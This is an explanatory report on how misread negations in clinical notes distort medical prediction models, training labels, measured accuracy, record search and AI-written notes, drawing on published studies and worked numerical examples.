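Repetition can also help when software counts mentions. In *Analysis of the effect of negation on information retrieval of medical data*, Koopman, Bruza and colleagues (2010) searched 81,617 US clinical reports for 15 commonly negated terms, using a search engine that ignored negation. On average, 86% of the top ten results were relevant. In the full lists of results, only 64% of the reports contained no negated mention of the term. The search engine ranked true cases higher because reports on patients with a rash, for example, tend to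 mention it repeatedly, while a report that rules one out usually does so once. A prediction model that receives the number of mentions, instead of a yes or no, might benefit in the same way.

The full lists also show that the errors fall unevenly across terms. Of the reports that mentioned distended neck veins, 75% negated them, compared with 17% for oedema (swelling caused by fluid). Doctors check the neck veins as part of a standard examination, so the term nearly always appears negated. A model that ignores negation would therefore get a nearly useless feature for neck veins and a fairly good one for oedema. The true shares are probably higher, because the researchers counted a term as negated only if it came directly after "no", "not", "negative" or "negative for".

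Two studies suggest that better negation handling improves the selection of patients. In *The Role of a Deep-Learning Method for Negation Detection*, Taylor and Harabagiu (2018) compared two neural networks for judging whether a finding was negated. They used a system that searches reports of electroencephalograms (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) for patients who meet a set of criteria, and the network designed for negation detection produced better groups of patients. In *Assertion modeling and its role in clinical phenotype identification*, Bejan, Vanderwende and colleagues (2012) found that classifying assertion status significantly improved the identification of patients with a given condition. Neither study controlled the error rate directly, so they cannot show how much each additional error worsens patient selection.

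### What a negated finding can tell a model

Removing negated findings also removes information, because a clinician usually has a reason to ask about a symptom or test for a disease. Slater and colleagues give the example of pain, which doctors regularly ask about when a patient has a disease that often causes it. Even a denial of pain is therefore some evidence of such a disease. The absence of a symptom can also be informative in itself, as when a patient with nerve damage feels no pain.

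Developers can encode a finding in three main ways. They can record every mention regardless of assertion status, drop the negated mentions, or create separate features for "present" and "absent". *Effective Representations of Clinical Notes* (2017) describes a system that used the third method because negated concepts may be informative.

To see what each method does, suppose a hospital has notes on 10,000 patients, and a model must estimate each patient's heart attack risk from what the notes record about chest pain.

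| Chest pain in the notes | Patients | Heart attacks | True risk | Learned risk, status ignored | Learned risk, negated mentions dropped | Learned risk, separate features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Absent | 3,000 | 60 | 2% | 4% | 0.8% | 2% |
| Not mentioned | 6,000 | 12 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

A model that ignores negation groups patients who have chest pain with those who deny it, so it underestimates the risk of those who have it. Dropping negated mentions instead groups patients who deny chest pain with those whose notes don't mention it, and the model then underestimates the risk of those who deny it. Only separate features for affirmed and negated mentions give the right risk for all three groups.

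These figures assume a perfect detector. If the detector misses 5% of the negations, and the misses are unrelated to who has a heart attack, 150 patients without chest pain are wrongly added to the "present" group, and the risk the model learns for that group falls from 10% to 9%. The learned risk falls to 7% at a 20% miss rate, and to 4% at 100%, which matches the "status ignored" column. These errors affect the second and third methods equally because both use the same "present" feature.

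No study seems to have compared all three methods in a prediction model, but *Understanding Negation and Family History to Improve Clinical Information Retrieval* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2014) compared similar ones in a search tool. The researchers tested the tool on 17,198 hospital visits, using 81 descriptions of patients a user might want to find. They used ConText to separate negated text from the rest and gave each type its own weight. A weight of 1 treats negated text like any other text, 0 removes it, and a negative weight lowers a patient's score when the negated text matches the search.

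| Treatment of negated text | Share of the top ten results that were relevant |
|---|---|
| Included like any other text | 44.7% |
| Removed | 49.0% |
| Counted against the patient (best single set of weights) | 49.8% |
| Best set of weights for each search | 62.7% |

The last figure is an upper limit that a working search tool is unlikely to reach, because the researchers chose the weights after seeing which patients were relevant. The weights also covered family history and ordinary text, so negation does not explain the whole gain. About 30% of the searches worked best when negated text counted towards a patient's relevance. Koopman and Zuccon suggest that a patient may have had the condition on admission and recovered by a later test, or that ConText may have wrongly marked a present condition as negated.

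Separate features for negated findings have drawbacks too. A negated finding is a clue to what the clinician suspected only if the clinician chose whether to record it. Where every examination includes the neck veins, "no distension" is little evidence of what the clinician suspected. A model that learns from such features may also depend on local recording habits. If a hospital introduces a template that lists chest pain as absent by default, the "absent" group will gain many low-risk patients, and the model will overestimate the group's risk.

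A model can also read the notes directly, without a separate negation detector. *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (2021) describes a transformer that does this with admission notes. Negation did not generally mislead the model, but the researchers found individual errors with medical phrases, such as treating "abstinent from alcohol" as a sign of alcohol dependence. The mistake is understandable because clinicians are probably more likely to write the phrase about someone who used to drink heavily.

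### Do better labels make better image models?

Misread negations can also reach a model through its labels. In *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) trained the same type of neural network on 224,316 chest X-rays, each time with labels from a different labeller. CheXpert uses rules, while CheXbert and VisualCheXbert are transformers. CheXbert was trained on the output of an automatic labeller and on experts' annotations, and VisualCheXbert predicts from the report what a radiologist would see in the image.

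The first two can label a finding as uncertain, so the researchers tried counting uncertain findings as absent and, separately, as present. They tested both the labels and the image models on 500 other X-ray studies whose images radiologists had labelled directly. The scores below are averages over eight categories, weighted by how common each one was.

| Source of the training labels | F1 score of the labels | AUC of the image model |
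|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, uncertain counted as absent | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| CheXpert, uncertain counted as present | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| CheXbert, uncertain counted as absent | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| CheXbert, uncertain counted as present | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| VisualCheXbert | 0.73 | 0.87 |

VisualCheXbert produced the best labels and the best image model, but very little of its advantage can come from better negation handling. In *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), a radiologist labelled the same 500 studies by reading only the summary section of each report. Measured against the images, these labels had an F1 score of 0.49 to 0.58, depending on how uncertain findings were counted. A labeller that understood every negation in those summaries would presumably score about the same.

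The main problem was that the summaries omitted findings. In intensive care, for instance, radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart unless it has changed. VisualCheXbert learned from the output of an image model, so it could link the wording of a report to conditions the report does not name.

The improvement was also uneven. For lung opacity (a cloudy area in the lung), VisualCheXbert's labels had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.69 for the next best, but the image model trained on them did no better. Most of the overall gain came from one condition, an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest, including the heart). Without it, VisualCheXbert's lead in AUC over the next best labels shrinks from about 0.04 to about 0.01, calculated from the published scores.

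The two CheXpert rows come closer to isolating the effect of assertion status, because they used the same reports, labeller and network and differed only in how they treated uncertain findings. Counting uncertain findings as present made the labels agree better with the images but made the image model worse. This drop, too, came from enlarged cardiomediastinum, where the AUC fell from 0.69 to 0.30. An AUC below 0.5 means the model tended to rank patients without the condition above patients with it.

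A possible explanation is that radiologists who report an enlarged heart often do not mention the broader category, enlarged cardiomediastinum. The labeller then leaves that category blank, and developers count blanks as absent. The network would therefore have been trained on many X-rays with a visibly large heart as examples of a normal cardiomediastinum, while its positive examples came from hedged remarks about other patients. Labels with a higher F1 score can produce a worse model if their errors follow a pattern that the network can learn.

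### Random errors and repeated ones

Neural networks can tolerate many wrong labels if the errors are random. Researchers tested this on ChestX-ray14, a large public set of chest X-rays. They mirrored some of the images to imitate situs inversus, a condition in which the organs are on the opposite side of the body. Because they knew which images they had mirrored, they could set the exact share of wrong labels. When 16% of the training labels were wrong, accuracy fell by 1.5%, and when 32% were wrong, it fell by 4.6%. But a heart on the wrong side is easy to see, and wrong labels may do more harm when a network has to learn to detect a subtle disease.

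Models that use notes can also tolerate some errors in the text. In *Assessing the Impact of the Quality of Textual Data on Feature Representation*, Sarwar, Jimeno Yepes and Cavedon (2025) predicted deaths among 35,774 intensive care patients from notes written in the first 24 hours. They used a language model to introduce misspellings and removed spaces between words until 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the words were wrong. Performance stayed fairly good when fewer than 10% of words were wrong and declined significantly from 10% upward, although some combinations of embeddings and XGBoost got worse earlier. Notes from Australian care homes had errors in about 7.5% of their words, and correcting them made no major difference to predictions of depression and falls.

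The 10% threshold should not be applied to misread negations, because a misspelled word mostly removes information, while a missed negation adds false information. The study may also have been unable to detect any effect of negation on its best-performing features, weighted word counts. Sarwar and colleagues removed stop words (very common words that developers often discard) before counting, and standard lists of these words often include "no" and "not". If their list did, the models using these counts never received the plainest negations.

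Percentages can also mislead because they may be calculated over different sets of labels. In the previous section's first pneumonia example, 2% of all the labels were wrong, but 28% of the positive ones were. A developer who compared the 2% with the tolerance found in the X-ray experiment would be far too optimistic.

The more basic difference is that negation errors tend to be systematic. The previous section's formula for observed prevalence also gives the share of positive labels in any group of patients. If the sensitivity and the false positive rate (1 − specificity) are the same for all patients, and the sensitivity is higher, patients at higher risk are still more likely to be labeled positive. A model trained on enough of these labels can therefore rank patients correctly, even though its risk estimates are wrong. If the false positive rate differs between patients, the ranking can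 change.

Suppose that 10% of patients with a new fever and 5% of patients with heart failure have pneumonia, and that the labeller finds 98% of the true cases in both groups. If it also wrongly labels 10% of the patients without pneumonia in each group as positive, 19% of the fever patients and 14% of the heart failure patients get a positive label, so pneumonia still correctly appears more common in the fever group.

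Now suppose that the heart failure patients have repeated chest X-rays, and that each report rules out pneumonia. Their false positive rate stays at 10%, but the rate among the fever patients is only 1%. Then 11% of the fever patients and 14% of the heart failure patients get positive labels. A model trained on these labels would rate the heart failure patients as higher risk, although their true risk is half that of the fever patients. More training data would not correct this, because the new labels would contain the same errors.

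Errors in features can follow similar patterns. If a clinician at a clinic for high-risk patients marks absent symptoms with a minus sign and the sign is misread, a model could learn to associate those symptoms with high risk.

An experiment could measure these effects directly. Researchers would start with notes in which annotators had marked the assertion status of every finding. They would deliberately mislabel 5%, 10% and 20% of the negations, once at random and once in the patterns that real detectors get wrong, and retrain the same prediction model on each version. They would take the outcome from a separate source, such as death records, to keep it free of the same errors.

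## How do wrong labels distort a model's measured accuracy?

Developers measure a model's accuracy by comparing its answers with a reference standard, the labels they treat as correct. If a labeller took those labels from clinical reports, some are wrong, and the comparison can count correct answers as mistakes or mistakes as correct. This can make a good model look poor, or make a model that has learned the labeller's mistakes look much better than it is.

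### A perfect model that appears to miss cases

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and a model that reads chest X-rays flags exactly those 100. The labeller also finds all 100, but it misreads some negations and gives a false pneumonia label to 45 of the other 900 patients (5%). The test data contain 145 positive labels. The model flagged only 100 of those patients, so its measured sensitivity is 69%, even though it made no mistakes. If the labeller wrongly marks 10% of the 900, there are 190 positive labels and the measured sensitivity is 53%.

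In general, let p be the prevalence, and let Se and Sp be the labeller's sensitivity and specificity. The labeller gives a correct positive label to a share p × Se of all patients and a false one to a share (1 − p) × (1 − Sp). A perfect model flags only the patients whose positive labels are correct, so:

apparent sensitivity = p × Se / (p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp))

This formula also gives the labeller's precision. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, 72% of the positive labels were correct when the detector missed 5% of negations, and 39% when it missed 20%. A perfect model would therefore appear to have a sensitivity of 72% in the first case and 39% in the second.

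The table shows the apparent sensitivity of a perfect model when the labeller finds every true case.

| Prevalence | Labeller's specificity 99% | Labeller's specificity 95% | Labeller's specificity 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 9% |
| 5% | 84% | 51% | 34% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 53% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 91% |

A labeller with high overall accuracy can still be unsuitable for testing models on rare conditions. In the study by Kreutzer and colleagues, 98.1% to 99.0% of GPT-4o's labels were correct, depending on the part of the arm. These figures do not give the specificity for each condition, but even a specificity of 99% would make a perfect model appear to miss about half the cases of a condition that affects 1% of patients.

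A labeller's published precision can be used to estimate how many cases a perfect model would appear to miss. *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset* (2022) describes a labeller that combined NegEx with the CheXpert labeller. Two radiologists reviewed its output for 1,000 reports and found that 89% of its pneumonia labels and 67% of its oedema labels were correct. Measured against those labels, a perfect model would appear to miss about one in nine pneumonia cases and a third of oedema cases.

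Missed negations do the most harm when a condition is rare. When it is common, the true cases that the labeller misses do more harm, because they lower a model's apparent specificity. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have a condition and the labeller misses 45 of them (5%), perhaps because it wrongly detects negations. A perfect model flags those 45 among the 145 patients with a negative label, so its apparent specificity is only 69%.

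Researchers simulated both effects in 2025 with 10,000 synthetic cases. They varied the sensitivity and specificity of a language-model labeller between 90% and 100%, did the same for the diagnostic model, and ran 5,000 random trials per setting. At 10% prevalence and a labeller specificity of 90%, a perfect model had an apparent sensitivity of about 53%. The abstract gives this figure for a specificity of 95%, but the results section and the formula both give it for 90%. At prevalences of 70% and 90%, the labeller's sensitivity mattered more than its specificity.

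In the simulation, measured accuracy was usually lower than true accuracy. That result depends on the assumption that the model and the labeller make their mistakes independently.

### Comparing imperfect models

Wrong labels can make the worse of two models score higher, even when the mistakes are independent. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 patients, with 100 true cases and 90 false labels.

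| | True sensitivity | True specificity | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 98% | 51% | 98% |
| Model B | 90% | 80% | 57% | 80% |

Model A has higher true sensitivity and specificity, but model B has higher apparent sensitivity. Model B raises many more false alarms, and about 18 of them happen to fall on patients wrongly labeled positive, so the test counts them as correct. This happens with only about two of model A's false alarms. Model B's other false alarms still lower its apparent specificity, so a developer who checks both measures is less likely to choose the wrong model.

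### When the model repeats the labeller's mistakes

The distortion is much larger if the model tends to raise false alarms for the same patients who have false labels. For example, a model with a true sensitivity and specificity of 90% finds 90 of the 100 true cases and raises 90 false alarms. Its measured accuracy depends on how many of those false alarms are for the 90 patients with a false label.

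| False alarms that match a false label | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | Apparent precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 89% | 50% |
| 9, as expected by chance | 52% | 90% | 55% |
| All 90 | 95% | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, the model appears never to raise a false alarm.

Such matches are likely when developers train and test a model on different parts of a dataset that the same labeller processed. An image model never sees the reports, but it can learn visible features that tend to go with the misread sentences. In the previous section's example, patients with heart failure received false pneumonia labels because radiologists repeatedly ruled pneumonia out. An image model trained on those labels could learn to treat an enlarged heart as a sign of pneumonia, and test labels with the same fault would count its wrong answers as correct. A model that reads notes can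 learn the mistake more directly, because its input may include the phrase that the labeller misread.

*Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning* (Büttner, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) showed this kind of masking. Dentists drew boxes around calculus (hardened plaque) on dental X-rays, and the researchers changed the size of the boxes. They trained a model on each version and tested it on both accurate and altered boxes. The model trained and tested on accurate boxes scored 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1.

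When the training boxes had twice the correct area, the score on accurate test data fell to 0.24. When the test boxes were enlarged by the same amount as the training boxes, the score did not fall significantly until the boxes were more than 60 times too large. The model had learned to draw oversized boxes, and these were scored as correct because the test boxes were oversized too. The fall to 0.24 is partly due to the scoring rule, which requires the predicted and correct boxes to overlap by half of their combined area. A perfectly centred box with twice the correct area only just meets that requirement.

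Inconsistent errors had the opposite effect, making the models look worse than they were. Büttner and colleagues left a third of the boxes accurate, enlarged a third and shrank a third, as if three annotators had shared the work. On test data with the same mixture, performance fell significantly once the altered boxes were 20% too large or too small, but on accurate test data it did not fall significantly until they were 30% off. The experiment did not measure the size of the effect for negation, but misread negations tend to follow patterns, so inflated accuracy is a real concern.

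Developers can avoid both distortions by testing on labels from another source. Jain and colleagues, for example, used radiologists' labels to compare chest X-ray labellers.

### What radiologists found when they checked the labels

Labels in widely used datasets often don't match what radiologists see. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) asked two radiologists to review images from two public datasets, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, both labelled by the CheXpert labeller. The radiologists reviewed 120 images from each dataset, 20 for each of six labels, and marked whether they agreed with each image's label. The table shows how often each radiologist agreed.

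| Label | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85% and 80% | 85% and 75% |
| Enlarged heart | 80% and 95% | 50% and 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55% and 70% | 70% and 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45% and 40% | 35% and 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30% and 40% | 20% and 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15% and 30% | 30% and 40% |
| All images | 52% and 59% | 49% and 50% |

If the radiologists were right, these rates are the precision of the labels, and therefore the sensitivity a perfect model would appear to have. A model that agreed with the second radiologist on every image would appear to detect only 15% of the pneumonia cases in CheXpert. The rates for single findings are rough because each label had only 20 images, so one image changes a rate by five percentage points.

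Rafferty and colleagues reproduce a report that shows how a negation can produce a false label. The patient had a history of lymphoma and a fever, and a doctor had ordered the X-ray "to evaluate for pneumonia". The radiologist described well-aerated lungs and concluded, "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia." (Consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or other material.) The labeller marked the image as showing pneumonia. The report mentions the disease twice, first as a possibility to check and then as something the radiologist saw no sign of, and misreading either mention would have been enough to cause the error.

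Much of the disagreement in the audit is unrelated to negation, because the radiologists compared the labels with images rather than with sentences. They disagreed with each other on about one image in five. In most of those cases, one accepted the label while the other saw no abnormality or could not make it out. The lung cancer figures also reflect the researchers' decision to treat the labeller's broader category "lung lesion" as lung cancer. Without that category, agreement rises to between 52% and 65%.

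The overall rates also don't estimate the share of wrong labels in the full datasets, because the audit included 20 images for every label, regardless of how common it was. Weighting the results by how often each label occurs in the researchers' larger selection of images gives agreement of roughly 69–73% for MIMIC-CXR and 55–57% for CheXpert.

A second check gives more direct evidence of errors by the labeller. Rafferty and colleagues read the original reports for 71 MIMIC-CXR images and 70 CheXpert images whose labels at least one radiologist had rejected. They judged that the report supported the radiologist for 61 of the MIMIC-CXR images and 64 of the CheXpert images. (The published counts for MIMIC-CXR add up to 74 instead of 71, so at least one is slightly wrong.) The reports supported the radiologist especially often when the radiologist had changed a disease label to "no finding",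 which is the pattern that missed negations would produce. But the researchers did not count negation errors separately from other misreadings, such as treating a suspected disease as confirmed.

Labels from language models can also differ from what radiologists see. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to extract findings from reports and a smaller model to match them to 12 labels. Three radiologists then judged each of 1,000 X-rays without seeing the report. For 619 of the X-rays, at least two of the three did not fully agree with the labels.

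The 62% is not an error rate for single labels. Wei and colleagues deliberately chose many images with several findings and counted "agree mostly" as disagreement, so one doubtful label out of three was enough for a radiologist to be counted as disagreeing. They drew their final 200 test images from the 381 on which at least two radiologists fully agreed with the labels. This removes many wrong labels but probably also images that are hard to interpret, so models may score higher on the test set than they would in a hospital.

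### Monitoring a model in use

A hospital needs to check whether a model remains accurate after it is put into use. Radiologists rarely have time to review every image again, so the hospital might run a labeller over their finished reports and compare the labels with the model's alerts. The measured sensitivity can then change even if the model stays the same. If the labeller finds every true case and has a specificity of 95%, a perfect model's apparent sensitivity would fall from 69% to 51% as the prevalence of pneumonia fell from 10% in winter to 5% in summer. A new report template that lists pneumonia as absent by default could have a similar effect by giving the labeller more negations to misread.

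Comparisons between patient groups can mislead in the same way. *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that a test of four labelling programs found differences by patients' age. Suppose a labeller has a specificity of 98% for younger patients and 92% for older ones, and 10% of each group have the disease. A perfect model would appear to find 85% of the cases among younger patients but only 58% among older ones, and the hospital might try to fix a bias that the model does not have.

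Monitoring a model against labelled reports could also hide its mistakes, even if the developers trained it on accurate labels. When the model wrongly flags pneumonia, a radiologist who sees the alert may write "no pneumonia" in a report that would otherwise not have mentioned the disease. If the labeller misses that negation, it records pneumonia, matching the model's error and making the model look more accurate than it is. This is an inference from how labellers work, not a measured effect.

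A hospital can correct the measured figures if it knows the labeller's error rates and the mistakes are independent. When the labeller misses no true cases, the apparent specificity is accurate, and the calculation is:

true sensitivity = (apparent sensitivity − (1 − labeller's precision) × (1 − model's specificity)) / labeller's precision

For the model whose false alarms match the false labels only by chance, this gives (0.52 − 0.47 × 0.10) / 0.53, or about 90%, which is correct.

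People have to estimate the labeller's error rates by checking a sample by hand, and they make mistakes too. Mukherjee and colleagues had a medical student and a first-year radiology resident create the reference labels for their test of language models on hospital notes. The two labelled different notes, so the researchers could not measure how well they agreed. The models' performance also varied substantially between conditions, so a hospital that used one average error rate for every condition would correct some figures too much and others too little.

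The correction fails when the model and the labeller make the same mistakes. For the model whose 90 false alarms all match false labels, the correction gives a sensitivity of 180%. The hospital would notice that this figure is impossible, but a smaller overlap could produce a believable figure that is still too high.

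## How do misread negations reach decisions about patients?

Misread negations can affect decisions about patients in four ways. They can put wrong labels into the data a model learns from, give an otherwise sound model a wrong fact about the current patient, or make a search of the record return the wrong answer. AI software that writes notes can also turn a patient's "yes" into a "no", which puts the error in the record itself. Researchers have counted errors of all these kinds but have rarely traced one to a decision, so their effect on decisions is mostly inferred.

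### A model trained on wrong labels

In the X-ray report that Rafferty and colleagues reproduce, a radiologist saw nothing to suggest pneumonia, but the labeller recorded pneumonia. One such error has little effect on a model trained on these labels. When there are thousands, the model learns to estimate how likely the labeller is to mark a patient as having pneumonia, not how likely the patient is to have it.

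Suppose a hospital wants doctors to consider antibiotics for every patient whose risk of pneumonia is at least 10%. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, the labeller found 98% of the true cases and gave a false label to 2% of the other patients, or to 8% when the detector missed 20% of negations. If these rates are the same for all patients, replacing the true prevalence with a patient's true risk in the formula for observed prevalence gives the risk that a model would estimate for that patient if it fit the labels perfectly.

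With a false label rate of 2%, the estimate reaches 10% for patients whose true risk is 8.3%, which is close to what the hospital intended. With a rate of 8%, it reaches 10% for patients whose true risk is only 2.2%. Doctors would then consider antibiotics for many patients who almost certainly don't have pneumonia, although the threshold in the software is still 10%.

A developer who checked only the model's AUC would not notice the error, because the ranking of patients stays correct. The error comes from the training data, so it would also affect patients whose own notes contain no negations.

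### A sound model with a wrong fact

A model trained on accurate data can still give bad advice if software misreads the current patient's note. Suppose a model estimates the risk of a blood clot in the lungs, and coughing up blood triples the odds. A patient without this symptom has a risk of 4%. If the software misses the negation in "denies coughing up blood", the estimate rises to 11%, and a hospital that scans everyone above 10% will order an unnecessary scan. If the software wrongly negates the symptom for a patient who is coughing up blood, the estimate falls from 11% to 4%, and the patient does not get a scan. These figures are invented, but the diagnostic tool in *NSIDDx* did count a patient's denial of this symptom as evidence for a diagnosis.

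Other information in the record can limit the effect of a misread negation. In the Russian study of heart patients, the negation detector made almost no difference to the models that also used laboratory results. That result is an average, though, so some patients' predictions could still have depended on one misread sentence.

Decision support such as an allergy alert may depend on a single entry. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated consultation about chest pain in which the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. The AI software that wrote the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. Fox and colleagues warn that such an entry could lead doctors to withhold aspirin from a patient with a suspected acute coronary syndrome. The software invented this allergy rather than misreading a negation, but a detector that missed the "no" in "no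 allergy to aspirin" would create the same entry.

### Which error costs more?

The better balance between missed and false negations depends on what each one leads to. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H the harm of treating one who does not. Treatment is worthwhile on average if:

risk × B > (1 − risk) × H, which is the same as risk > H / (H + B)

A 10% threshold for antibiotics implies that leaving a case of pneumonia untreated is nine times as bad as treating a patient who doesn't have it.

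For pneumonia, a missed negation can lead to unnecessary antibiotics, which can have side effects and encourage resistant bacteria. A doctor who accepts the diagnosis may also stop looking for the real cause of a cough. A false negation can delay treatment of a serious infection, which is usually worse for the patient.

The total harm depends on the number of errors of each kind as well as the harm each one does. At the 5% miss rate, the example of 10,000 patients had 190 false cases and 10 overlooked ones. If each label led directly to a treatment decision, and one overlooked case did as much harm as nine unnecessary treatments, the 10 overlooked cases would do as much harm as 90 unnecessary treatments. The 190 false cases would do about twice as much.

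Gkotsis, Velupillai and colleagues (2016), in *Don't Let Notes Be Misunderstood*, collected 6,066 sentences containing "suicide" or a related word from the records of a large mental health provider in London. An annotator marked 3,125 of them (52%) as negated, as in "denies suicidal thoughts". A keyword search that treated every mention as affirmed would have been wrong about more than half of the sentences.

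The researchers wrote a grammar-based detector and compared it with pyConTextNLP, a version of ConText, using NegEx's trigger lists.

| | Grammar-based detector | pyConTextNLP |
|---|---|---|
| Missed negations, out of 3,125 negated mentions | 331 | 172 |
| False negations, out of 2,941 other mentions | 159 | 208 |
| All errors | 490 | 380 |

PyConTextNLP made fewer errors, but Gkotsis and colleagues wanted to find patients at high risk, so they prioritised recognising mentions that were not negated. Their detector found 49 more of these than PyConTextNLP but missed 159 more negations, or about three for each additional mention found. It is therefore the better choice only if overlooking a real mention of suicide does more than about three times as much harm as a false alarm.

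That seems a reasonable judgement for a program that prompts a clinician to talk to a patient again. It is less obvious for one that triggers something more intrusive, or produces so many alerts that clinicians start to ignore them. The same detector could suit one use and not another, so a hospital cannot choose a detector by a single F1 score, which does not reflect these consequences.

The comparison also counts mentions rather than patients. The annotators went by wording, not clinical meaning, so they marked "low risk of suicide" as not negated, along with statements about a patient's relatives or friends. Even a detector that matched every annotation would need further steps to find the patients at risk. Gkotsis and colleagues planned to use their detector in a model of suicide risk. Velupillai, Epstein and colleagues turned to similar methods in *Identifying Suicidal Adolescents from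 Mental Health Records Using Natural Language Processing* because few studies had measured suicidal behaviour in large groups of adolescents.

### A record search that loses the negation

Some software answers a clinician's question about a patient by finding relevant facts in the record and passing them to a language model. *ClinicalBench* sets out how such software can lose a negation that a detector has already read correctly. With the sentence "patient denies chest pain", this can happen as follows:

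1. The detector marks chest pain as absent.
2. The software converts the finding to a standard format. OMOP, a format for research databases, excludes negated conditions from its table of conditions. FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records, has a field for whether a condition is confirmed or refuted, but only for entries of the type "condition".
3. The software stores the facts in a knowledge graph, a network that links the patient to symptoms, diseases and drugs. Many such graphs record the link between the patient and chest pain without recording that the patient denied it.
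4. A search for chest pain finds the link and passes it to the language model, which has no way of knowing about the denial.

If the software drops the finding at the second step, a symptom the patient denied looks the same as one nobody asked about. If it keeps the finding but drops the negation label, the patient appears to have the symptom. Searching the original notes avoids this loss, but a similarity search may still return a passage that means the opposite of what the clinician was looking for.

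*ClinicalBench* describes EpiKG, a system that labels every fact in its graph as present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical, historical or family history, and records when the fact applied. Its developer, Alex Stinard, tested it with 400 questions about 43 hospital patients, in nine categories such as negation, uncertainty and the order of events. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly, according to an automatic scoring program.

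| Information given to the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None about the patient | 21.8% |
| Passages found by matching words | 52.0% |
| Facts from the graph and passages, without labels | 50.0% |
| The same, with labels for assertion status and time | 46.2% |
| The same, with a search that depends on the type of question | 60.2% |
| The same, with the type of question known in advance | 68.5% |
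| All of the patient's notes | 59.2% |

Adding the labels raised accuracy by 22.7 percentage points on questions about negation, or about 25 questions, and by 15 points on questions about uncertainty. But accuracy fell by 30 points on questions about past illnesses and by 45 points on questions about the order of events. Overall, the model answered about 15 fewer questions correctly, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

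The labels did not help with these other questions because the search still handled every question the same way. In one example from the paper, a patient had gallstones during an earlier hospital stay. The graph labelled them as present, which was correct when the doctor wrote the note. When the model was asked about the patient's past conditions, it received this out-of-date label and gave the wrong answer.

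EpiKG's final version first uses keywords to sort questions by type. For questions about the patient's current state, it selects facts that still apply. For questions about past illnesses, it selects facts labelled as past and conditions that appear in an earlier stay but not the latest one. For questions about changes, it compares the stays. With this step, accuracy rose from 46.2% to 60.2%. A negation label is therefore useful only if the search accounts for which questions the label matters to and when it applied.

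The experiment does not isolate the effect of assertion status, because EpiKG added labels for status and time together. The final version also gave the model different instructions for each type of question, which may account for some of the gain. That version did only one percentage point better than a model given all the notes, so a hospital whose patients' records fit into a model's input might gain little overall from the more complicated system.

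The defective reference answers mentioned earlier also distort the scores. Stinard, who built both the system and the test, put their share at 56%, and two outside physicians put it at 61–64%. The main cause was itself an error of assertion status. The program that generated the answers treated "history of" heart failure as resolved, whereas clinicians use the phrase for a chronic disease. In eight further questions, the reference answer attributed a relative's disease to the patient.

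The scoring program agreed with Stinard's judgement on only 54% of the answers he checked. When two outside physicians judged answers to 50 questions, both accepted 23 of EpiKG's answers and 12 of those the model gave without any information about the patient. This comparison shows that a model needs the patient's record, but it doesn't show whether the model needs the labels. One of the physicians, however, accepted almost the same share of both sets of answers (66% versus 64%).

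### When AI software writes the note

An ambient scribe is a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. If the patient says a knee is swollen and the scribe writes "denies swelling", the error is in the record before any negation detector processes it. Even a perfect detector would then correctly mark swelling as negated in the note, and so pass on a false statement about the patient.

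In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) measured how often GPT-4 wrongly negates facts when it writes clinical notes. They had it write 450 notes from transcripts of consultations, mostly between doctors and actors, and recruited 50 doctors to compare the notes with the transcripts. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.5%) contained something the transcript did not support. Of those, 56 (29%) negated a clinically relevant fact, about one for every eight notes.

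Asgari and colleagues considered these the most concerning of the unsupported statements. Most were in the plan for the patient's care and contradicted what someone had said in the consultation. Someone who reads the note later and was not there may not be able to tell which version is true.

The rate of one in eight is probably too high for current software. The researchers used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and included 18 set-ups, some of which worked badly. For example, asking the model to list the facts before writing the note produced 25 major unsupported statements in 25 notes, compared with 4 for a simpler prompt. When clinicians wrote the notes, they made slightly more unsupported statements than the model but left out less. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a company that develops this kind of software.

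Fox and colleagues tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations, using recordings and transcripts of simulated consultations and scenarios they had written themselves. This produced 565 notes. A language model searched the notes and flagged 5,898 possible errors as important. Two models then tried to refute each one, and a third decided when they disagreed. The 618 findings that were not rejected came from 177 notes, or 31% of the total.

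Reversed statements were a small part of the total. A search for denials recorded as reports, or the reverse, produced 167 candidates, of which 24 remained after checking. In one consultation, a patient reported inflamed knees and the doctor found swelling and redness, but the note said the patient denied both. A program that searched this note for signs of an infected joint would find two of the most important ones listed as absent. More than one of the products made this kind of error.

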